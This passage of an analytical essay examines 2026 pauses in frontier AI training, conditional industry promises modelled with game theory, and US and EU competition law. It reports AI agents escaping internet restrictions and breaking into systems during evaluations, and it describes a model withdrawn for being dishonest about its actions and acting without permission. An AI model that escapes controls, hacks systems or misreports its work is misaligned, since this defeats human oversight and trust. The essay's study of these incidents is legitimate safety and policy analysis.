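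Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.

OpenAI announced its August halt on the 18th. During the two weeks, it strengthened security in its research environments, had people attack its systems to find weaknesses, and expanded its monitoring, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Smaller training runs continued, partly to gather evidence about whether the larger run would be safe. OpenAI restarted the larger run ten days after the announcement, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

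The September halt followed another escape, in which an agent found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company stopped work on its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). On 30 November, OpenAI cited the pause as a safety decision that put it at a real competitive disadvantage, made without knowing whether other labs kept to comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* noted that it was still unclear whether the pause was in force.

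GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but dropped the plan on 28 September because the model was less honest than its predecessor about its actions and more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further. Altman described the decision as the normal course of business, which seems right. Withholding a faulty product does not in itself slow a company's research, although these faults were the kind that people who favour pacing worry about.

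Anthropic had already held back one model, Mythos, from February to June. That summer, after finding the three break-ins by its own models, it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it reported on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had found the break-ins by reviewing its evaluation runs, which numbered 141,000 according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

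Anthropic's delay to its next model, announced on 30 November, did not follow an incident, according to Amodei. The company is using the time to move more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens already moved. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it has also set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Before using a major new algorithm in training, Anthropic now assesses whether it would make a model harder to monitor.

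Outsiders cannot check the original start date, but there is some evidence that it was delayed. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches, otherwise scornful of the announcement, believes the prospectus because a false statement in it would carry legal risk.

### Is the wait in force, and are releases on hold?

News reports describe Anthropic's 14-day wait differently. *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* (Global News) reported that Anthropic "will wait 14 days", while *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) called it a trial. In Amodei's own words, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Anthropic "will adopt, as an experiment, a short waiting period". Anthropic has therefore committed to the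 rule for its coming frontier models, but only on trial. It may lengthen the wait, and it has not promised to keep the rule in place. The announcement does not show that any model has yet gone through the 14 days.

The two-week wait begins when training ends and gives people time to examine the new model before it influences the next one. Mynavi News explained that once Anthropic has approved the model for internal use, staff can apply it to safety and security research immediately. The wait therefore slows Anthropic only if staff would otherwise have started using the model for capability research within those two weeks. If the checks before internal use take that long anyway, the wait causes no delay.

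Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the offer of a two-week wait per generation hopelessly small. Even if self-improving AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, which he considers optimistic, the waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei himself wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for each significantly more powerful model. Two weeks may be enough to spot a glaring fault, but not to find its cause and retrain the model.

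Some general releases are on hold too. Johnson's opening paragraphs don't separate this hold from the six-week training delay, but the passage he quotes from Amodei does. Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. Separately, it limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* also treats the release hold and the training delay separately.

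Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months. Updates to Fable and Mythos came out on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Amodei did not say which launches he had delayed or when the hold began, so these updates do not contradict him. Customers keep the models they already have but must wait for an unspecified number of newer ones.

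### How a halt goes wrong

Anthropic will extend its delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. This condition may be honest, since nobody knows how long good security takes, but rivals cannot tell in advance what would satisfy Anthropic. In August OpenAI would not say when its slowdown had begun or when its normal pace would return, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. Anthropic's condition for releases is better, because outsiders could test its misuse classifiers if the company published the standard they must meet.

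A joint halt also needs a rule for what happens if time runs out before the parties agree. If the halt expires automatically, those who want to race can drag out the talks. If it continues automatically, so can those who want to stop for good or who are behind and want time to catch up. One remedy is to have an outside body decide by a fixed date.

Work can also shift to places or methods that the halt does not cover. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene flew to Porton Down in England because it needed a P4 laboratory. Genentech succeeded first by building the gene from chemicals, a method that the restrictions on human DNA did not cover. Neither team broke the rules, and the Harvard team moved to a safer laboratory than its own. The result is worse when a company stops a project at home and a partner with weaker safeguards takes it over.

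During a halt, staff at an AI developer can continue some of the restricted work through activities that are still allowed, such as testing ideas on small training runs when they cannot start a large one. During Anthropic's 14-day period, an engineer could ask the new model for a better monitoring tool and find that the tool also speeds up training. Tech Trenches notes that the company itself decides what counts as safety research, which the rule allows, and what counts as capability research, which it does not.

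This work can produce a burst of activity when the halt ends. Suppose a developer postpones a 20-week training run by six weeks, and its small experiments during that time turn up a method that needs 20% less computing power. The run now takes 16 weeks and finishes only two weeks late. The shorter delay need not matter if the developer completed the planned safeguards during the six weeks, but a rival that also postponed its run by six weeks and stopped its experiments would have lost much more time. OpenAI and Anthropic both continued smaller-scale research during their halts.

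The flu researchers' pause covered only experiments on H5N1, a bird flu virus. Seven months after it ended, Fouchier, Kawaoka and others announced plans for similar experiments on H7N9, another bird flu virus.

Developers could avoid such a burst by restarting in stages, as the biologists did after Asilomar. They could begin with a run no larger than their last one and let an evaluator check the result before anyone starts a bigger run. In measuring a run's size, they would have to count improved methods as well as computing power, or the first run after the halt could bring the largest jump in capability yet.

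## Making promises that depend on what rivals do

A developer can promise to hold back on the condition that its rivals do too. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Lawfare read this as a market leader's offer to halt work on its most lucrative products. Tech Trenches argued that Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge, because at least one of those developers would never slow down or pause.

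The objection is strongest when a promise requires every rival to join, but not all promises do. An unconditional promise binds its maker whatever rivals do. A promise with an exit also binds its maker immediately, but allows it to withdraw if a rival doesn't keep to the same terms. A threshold promise takes effect only once enough parties have made it.

### Five labs and one promise

Suppose each of five labs would lose 10 by holding back. Each lab that holds back makes the world safer, which is worth 3 to every lab, including itself.

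| Labs holding back | Payoff to each that holds back | Payoff to each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | – |

Holding back always leaves a lab 7 worse off than carrying on, because it gives up 10 and gets only 3 of the benefit. An unconditional promise to hold back therefore hurts the lab that makes it, even though the five labs together gain 5.

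Now suppose the promise binds only if all five labs sign. If the other four sign, a lab gets 5 by signing and 0 by refusing, because its refusal cancels the deal. If another lab refuses, the deal is cancelled anyway, so signing makes no difference. Signing is therefore each lab's best choice.

The drawback of requiring every lab to join is that any one of them can block the agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it. Several never have, so it is still not in force.

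If the deal takes effect once four of the five labs sign, one refusal can't stop it. Suppose every lab means to sign but has an independent 10% chance of being unable to, perhaps because its board objects. All five would then sign 59% of the time, but at least four would sign 92% of the time. Three signatures would be too few, because three labs holding back would each get a payoff of −1.

However, a lab that expects the other four to sign can now stay out and keep 12. The four that sign get 2 each, which still beats 0, so they have no reason to withdraw. The difficulty is that every lab would like to be the fifth. A lab's signature gains it 2 if exactly three others sign, but costs it 7 if all four do. If each of the others signs with probability *q*, these balance when

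2 × 4*q*³(1 − *q*) = 7*q*⁴, which gives *q* = 8/15.

If each of the five labs signs with that probability, at least four sign only 23% of the time. The labs could avoid this by agreeing beforehand which of them may stay out, or by making any lab that stays out lose more than 7.

People may also refuse to join an agreement unless everyone does. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), groups of four players decided whether to set up a body that would punish members for not contributing to a public good. Players were mostly unwilling to set it up unless all four joined, even when a smaller group would have gained from it.

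### Leaving when a rival defects

Under an exit clause, by contrast, the labs start holding back at once. Suppose all five do so and get 5 each per quarter, and all of them stop once they discover that one has cheated. The cheat gets 12 per quarter instead of 5 until the others notice, then 0 instead of 5. If they notice after one quarter, it has gained 7, and it loses more than that over the next two quarters. If they take a year to notice, it has gained 28, and the lost cooperation takes nearly a year and a half to cancel that, so a lab that expects the race to be over by then has no reason to keep its promise.

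The four honest labs would also hurt themselves by leaving, because they would get 2 each if they carried on without the cheat and 0 if they all stopped. A potential cheat may therefore doubt that they would leave, unless the agreement ends automatically. A lab that wants to get out can also claim that a rival has defected, so the agreement has to define defection.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

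The five labs know exactly what holding back is worth. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a harder case in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), an experiment with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could put up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each, into a common pot. If the pot fell short of a danger point, every member of the group lost €15. Students could propose a target and pledge an amount beforehand, but the pledges were not binding.

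When the students knew that the danger point was 150 chips, most groups avoided the loss. A student might lose €15 by keeping back a single €1 chip. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when students knew only that the danger point was between 100 and 200 chips, contributions collapsed and the loss became almost inevitable.

This is because each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the student who pays €1 for it, so the uncertainty turns the coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma.

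In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that groups often avoided disaster when it was narrow but almost never when it was wide. With the payoffs above, an extra chip is worth contributing only when the range is narrower than about 15 chips, so a modest improvement in knowledge changes nothing unless it brings the range below that width.

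Other experiments had broadly similar results. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, found that uncertainty about the target also hurt groups of six who contributed over several rounds, especially when they did not know the odds. Dannenberg worked on all three studies, so they are not independent. Knowing the target is not always enough, either. In an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues (2008), *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma*, only half of the groups of six reached a known target, even when missing it meant a 90% chance of losing their remaining money.

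Experiments with students can show how a change in the rules changes people's incentives, and whether people respond as theory predicts. *Laboratory Experiments: Professionals Versus Students* (Fréchette, 2015) reviewed 13 experiments and found that in most of them the two groups behaved similarly enough to support the same conclusions. But the student experiments can't show how often AI companies would succeed, because the players were equals, the experimenters counted every chip, and nobody doubted that the danger was real. Cooperation should be harder for developers in some ways, since they are at different distances from the frontier, can hide what they do and disagree about the danger. However, they also deal with one another for years and can sign contracts, which should help.

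Pledges alone may not help much. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a process like that of the Paris climate agreement in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016). Letting players review one another's pledges affected what they promised more than what they contributed.

### What companies promised governments

AI companies have mostly made unconditional promises to governments. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments at the White House, such as testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

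*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed guide based on the commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how scores the same as one that leaves them exposed, and companies have good reasons not to publish their security arrangements. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how safe the companies are, but a better measure of how much a rival could learn about whether the others were keeping their promises.

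At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, some from outside the United States, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Four more companies joined later.

Twelve of the twenty companies eventually published a framework. xAI produced a draft as the Paris summit opened and promised to update it within three months, but took about six. Because xAI had set a deadline, anyone could see that the update was late.

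*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had specified what capabilities would make them pause development, although the Seoul promise depends on their doing so. The grades apply only to the documents, so a company could score well and then ignore its own framework.

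In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended such vagueness before he joined Anthropic. He compared companies' early commitments to the first version of a product, released to find out what is wrong with it. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions. That is reasonable for a company learning to manage its own risks, but less helpful to a rival that has to decide today whether to wait, because the rival can't rely much on a promise that may soon change.

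### What developers' policies say about competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

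These conditions make the exit narrower than it sounds, and other developers would at least learn from the public admission that something had changed. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. The test of overall risk is also easier to pass after a rival has released a dangerous model, because another one then adds less risk. If several developers had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards towards those of the least careful company and truthfully say that it had added little risk.

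Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

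Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. An appendix contains commitments for cases where Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. For the strongest safeguards, this version replaces an unconditional promise with a conditional one.

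Anthropic gave several reasons:

- **Rivals.** If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.
- **Unclear thresholds.** In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. This weakened the case it could make to other companies and governments.
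- **Slow governments.** It had hoped that governments would help by the time models became more dangerous, but American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** It cited a RAND report which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

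According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, supporters of the change also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since reaching one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The argument about rivals fits the five-lab example, where a lab that holds back alone loses 7. The unclear thresholds resemble those in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, where people stopped contributing when they did not know where the danger began. But Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which one careful developer paused while others raced on, had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise before finding out how much it would lose by keeping it.

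Critics were angrier about the broken promise than about the new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credited Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but argued that people had relied on the old commitments and that breaking them made later coordination harder between labs and with governments. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, responded to the criticism he expected in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers did not adhere to similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that if Anthropic meant the policy to depend on other companies, it could have said so directly.

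The commenter has the stronger argument. Warning that the promise may change lets the company abandon it, but a rival can't learn from the warning which action would cause the company to do so. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic is more candid about what it will do alone. That policy is also easy to rewrite, and Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

The original promise may still have some lasting effect. Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that such frameworks later informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Unconditional promises can spread like this while they are easy to keep. Anthropic found the safeguards for its third safety level manageable, and changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, where it expected the safeguards to be unmanageable.

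### The White House Accord, clause by clause

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the accord's subtitle as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the accord's wording.

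| Clause | What the signatories agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely | Who answers for the combined effect of all their models |
| Internal controls | To monitor models in training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" | How good the controls must be, and whether work stops if they fail |
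| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any problems | How quickly |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have someone independent assess whether the controls work as intended | Which auditor and which tests |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the controls, receive reports and ensure that problems are fixed | What happens if the committee and the management disagree |
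| Meetings | To meet and establish standards and best practices | What the standards will require |
| Future law | That it "may make sense" to turn these steps into laws or regulations | When, and which steps |
| Closing | To do all this whether or not anyone requires it | What happens to a company that does not |

The promise about hacking is the easiest for outsiders to test, because another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would plainly breach it. The audit clause is weaker than it looks because, as Business Standard noted, the accord doesn't provide for a common auditor or testing method. An auditor who checks only whether controls work "as intended" could also pass a company whose controls were intended to do very little.

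None of these duties depends on what rivals do. They took effect without a minimum number of signatures, and they do not lapse if a company leaves. That is sensible for precautions that require little sacrifice. If each lab in the five-lab example gave up 2 instead of 10 by holding back, it would gain 1 by doing so alone and need no promise from the others. Slowing down is a much larger sacrifice, and as Gan noted, the accord does not require it.

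Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Amodei welcomed it but argued in November that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to Infocom, a Greek technology outlet. If he is right, public safety depends more on how the least careful signatory behaves than on how many companies sign.

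The clause on meetings may turn out to matter most. Reuters reported in *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* that on 22 November Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Altman backed him and linked the idea to the accord's promise of shared standards. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better).

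A numerical limit would give developers a known line, as in the experiments where groups succeeded, but they would not know where the danger starts. A developer that thinks the line is too cautious will still want to cross it, so crossing it needs its own penalty. Pachocki also conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI has begun publishing its own figures, but outsiders cannot verify them.

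### Drafting a promise that others can rely on

The promises made so far leave out much of what a rival would need to know before relying on them.

| Promise | Named parties | Observable condition | Deadline | Cost for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2024 | Yes | Publication of a framework, but not whether the company follows it | February 2025 for the frameworks | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI's exit clause, 2025 | Any frontier developer | A rival's release, though OpenAI judges the risk | None | A public admission |
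| Anthropic's conditional pledge, June 2026 | Developers "at or near the frontier" | Others verifiably slowing, with no system yet to verify it | None | None stated |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Yes | Break-ins by models, and whether auditors and committees exist | Added in December | None stated |
| OpenAI's common limits, November 2026 | Not yet | Perplexity and other measurements | None | None stated |

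**The promise should name the parties.** The phrase "other developers at or near the frontier" lets a company argue that a small lab in another country counts and has not joined. If the promise instead listed five companies and took effect once four had joined, one refusal could no longer excuse the rest, which would answer most of Tech Trenches' objection.

**A conditional promise works better when outsiders can observe whether its condition has been met.** Companies could easily dispute whether "our rivals behave responsibly." A better condition is "if no signatory starts a training run above this amount of computing power," provided that somebody can measure the computing power used. Measurements of AI progress can work too, but whoever makes them may need access to the company. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that, after Anthropic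 let METR review internal data and interview staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

A conditional promise should include two dates. The offer lapses if too few companies have signed by the first date, so that no company has to keep its plans open indefinitely. The restriction ends on the second date unless the parties renew it. For example, four of the five companies might have to sign by 31 March for a limit on training runs to apply until 30 September.

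**A deposit can make breaking the promise cost more than it gains.** In the five-lab example, a lab that breaks the promise while the other four keep it gains 7, so each lab could deposit 8 with an outsider and forfeit it for breaking the promise. A real deposit would have to exceed the value of the lead a developer could win by breaking its promise, which may be billions of dollars. Loss of reputation is a doubtful substitute for a deposit. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

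## Staying within competition law

Named parties, a firm date and a deposit make a promise easier for rivals to rely on, but they also make it easier for a court to find that the rivals made an agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains someone, so the Supreme Court reads the section as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints.

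An agreement to slow down can break competition law because companies compete on quality as well as price. The Indian Express gave the example of four carmakers. Each could independently decide to add a safety feature before releasing its next model, or all four could agree not to make faster cars for several years. Drivers may have to wait for a faster car in either case, but only the agreement raises an antitrust problem.

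The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can all sue. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss, so a company faces a financial risk even if the government believes its motives are good.

### Condemned outright or weighed for effects

Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, or in themselves, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide markets or restrict output. The plaintiff has to prove that the agreement existed, and the defendants cannot defend it by showing that it had benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They consider how much the agreement harms competition, what benefits it brings, and whether the companies could have achieved those benefits with a milder restriction.

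The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court would view a promise to slow capability development together very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The firm considers this distinction decisive for a pacing agreement. Careful wording would not help much, though, if the companies then slowed down together because of a private agreement.

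A worthy aim does not make an agreement legal if it is a kind that competition law bans outright. In 1983 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. Higher fees might have improved their clients' defence, but in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal regardless.

Courts sometimes weigh the benefits and harms of an agreement to restrict output instead of condemning it automatically. The Supreme Court did so in 1984 with a college sports association's limits on televised football, because teams cannot play one another without agreeing on some rules. It still struck the limits down. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts may also hesitate to condemn an arrangement they have little experience of. Developers could argue that an agreement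 to pause after a failed safety test is such an arrangement, but they would find it harder to argue that, like sports teams, they need one another to have a product at all.

### Carmakers, engineers and carmakers again

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed to develop pollution controls jointly and to install them only on dates they all accepted. According to the department, the carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, but fitted them to the 1966 models after the state approved other companies' devices. The carmakers settled that October without admitting guilt. They promised not to agree on delays in future and to license their existing pollution-control patents free of charge.

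The case was settled, so no court decided whether the carmakers had broken the law. But the allegations show how joint research can lead to collective delay, because a company gains nothing by finishing a device early if none of them will install one before the others do.

The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from quoting prices until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that bidding would reward cheap and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that the rule of reason doesn't allow a defendant to argue that competition itself is unreasonable. It also noted that the ban covered simple projects as well as complicated ones. This is the most awkward of the three cases for AI developers, because their main reason for slowing down together is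 that competition makes them less careful.

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. Diesel cars can inject a liquid called AdBlue to remove most of the nitrogen oxides from their exhaust. The companies discussed the size of the AdBlue tanks and assured one another that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by reporting the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel only for restricting technical development, without any price-fixing. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the tanks.

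Both groups of carmakers held back a safeguard, whereas AI developers would hold back a possibly dangerous product while they worked on safeguards. That is a large moral difference, but the engineers' case suggests that it would count for less in an American court. The European case also shows why a shared safety standard should be a minimum. If developers agreed to run 100 escape tests on each model and not to advertise having run 200, they would repeat the carmakers' mistake.

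### From shared flaws to shared limits

No court has yet ruled on safety cooperation between AI developers. The grades below are estimates based on older cases, Felstead's analysis and an article from the legal publisher Mondaq.

| Activity | Legal risk | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities | Low | Rises if companies add launch plans or training costs |
| Common tests | Low to moderate | Rises if companies also agree what each must do with the results |
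| Common release thresholds | Moderate to high | Falls if an open standards body sets them and each company decides whether to follow |
| Agreed dates for releases or pauses | High | Falls if a law sets the dates |
| Agreed limits on training | Highest | Falls if a law sets the limits |

A warning that a certain trick gets past a model's safeguards helps rivals repair their own models and reveals little about anyone's business. Mondaq groups incident reports and defensive techniques with such warnings. It treats discussions of capabilities, release timing and spending on training as closer to breaching competition law, because developers compete on them.

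Shared tests are fairly safe under competition law as long as each company draws its own conclusions. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models. Felstead regrets that they did not include unreleased models, which would have let them find problems sooner. But testing those would also have shown each company how far the other had got, so an outside evaluator would be a better choice.

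The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, belongs mostly at the low end of the scale. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced an agreement among them to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Sharing information about capabilities is the riskiest part, because a member that reports a worrying new skill in an unreleased model helps the others look for it in theirs but also tells them what it will soon be able to sell. The Forum has published very little about how the sharing works, so outsiders cannot tell how well it separates safety information from commercial information.

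Felstead also examines the versions of coordinated pausing described earlier. A developer that stops by itself after a failed test runs little risk, since Section 1 requires an agreement. This holds even if its rivals stop too, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour is not enough to show an agreement. A contract to pause carries considerable risk, and so does a mutual auditor, the version that Alaga and Schuett preferred. Each developer would sign only with the auditor, but each would be promising to stop when a rival's model failed, and a court could treat the separate contracts as a restraint agreed among the developers.

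Conditional promises have a similar weakness. If a developer publicly offers to slow down on the condition that four named rivals do the same, and the rivals accept, a plaintiff can describe the exchange as an offer and an acceptance. The common limits that Jakub Pachocki proposed for OpenAI and its rivals in November would fall in the bottom row of the table if the companies adopted them by agreement.

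Business customers also risk breaching competition law when they coordinate. An insurer may decide on its own to keep its claims handlers for another year, but an agreement among rival insurers not to automate claims could restrain competition. Workers have more freedom to coordinate, because American competition law exempts much of what unions do.

### What the government can promise

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a policy statement that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cybersecurity threats, such as the signatures of malicious software, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers much of what developers would want to tell one another after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, but it does not cover an agreement about when to release a model. It also gives only the two agencies' view of the law. Judges may find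 it persuasive, but it does not prevent customers or states from suing.

In 2000 the two agencies published broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including safety zones in which they would not normally object. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reported that the agencies withdrew them in December 2024, asked the public about a replacement in February 2026, and had not issued one by July.

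A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review of a particular plan. The company describes what it intends to do, and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. In 2000 the department used this procedure to clear an electricity research institute's plan for sharing information about cyber threats. For developers, a review would suit a defined project such as a common test, because the department can examine who will see which data. The answer can take months and applies only to the conduct described. The department can later change its mind, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

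The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection against private plaintiffs. Under the act, courts must judge a qualifying joint research venture by the rule of reason. If the members notify the government within 90 days, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss, not three times as much. Two developers could use the act for a joint safety laboratory. But it generally does not cover agreements that restrict what members sell or what other research they do, which are the restrictions a slowdown would require. Holland & Knight therefore calls the protection partial.

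Only Congress can create a new exemption. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow one for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data from American models. In September a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the proposal had been added to the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The exemption would further reduce the legal risk for the top row of the table, but not for the bottom rows.

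Official encouragement does not protect an agreement from competition law the way a statute can. In the 1930s oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1940. If AI developers agreed on training limits at a White House meeting, they could not safely rely on the officials' presence as a defence.

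### The argument over a waiver

In his September essay, Dario Amodei wrote that the government did not need to take part in talks between developers but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded three days later that companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were asking for protection from challengers, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". The Indian Express noted that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and had not named Anthropic.

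The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust division, said on 17 September that anyone from a frontier developer could have a meeting, but nobody had asked for one. He was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

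OpenAI agreed with Kanter on that point. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver and compared them to airlines helping one another with safety (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). OpenAI and Anthropic may have disagreed less than they seemed to, because Lehane was talking about safety discussions, most of which belong near the top of the table, while Amodei also wanted developers to agree on limits to their progress. Lehane's comparison does not extend to such limits, since airlines share reports of faulty parts but do not agree to postpone buying faster aircraft.

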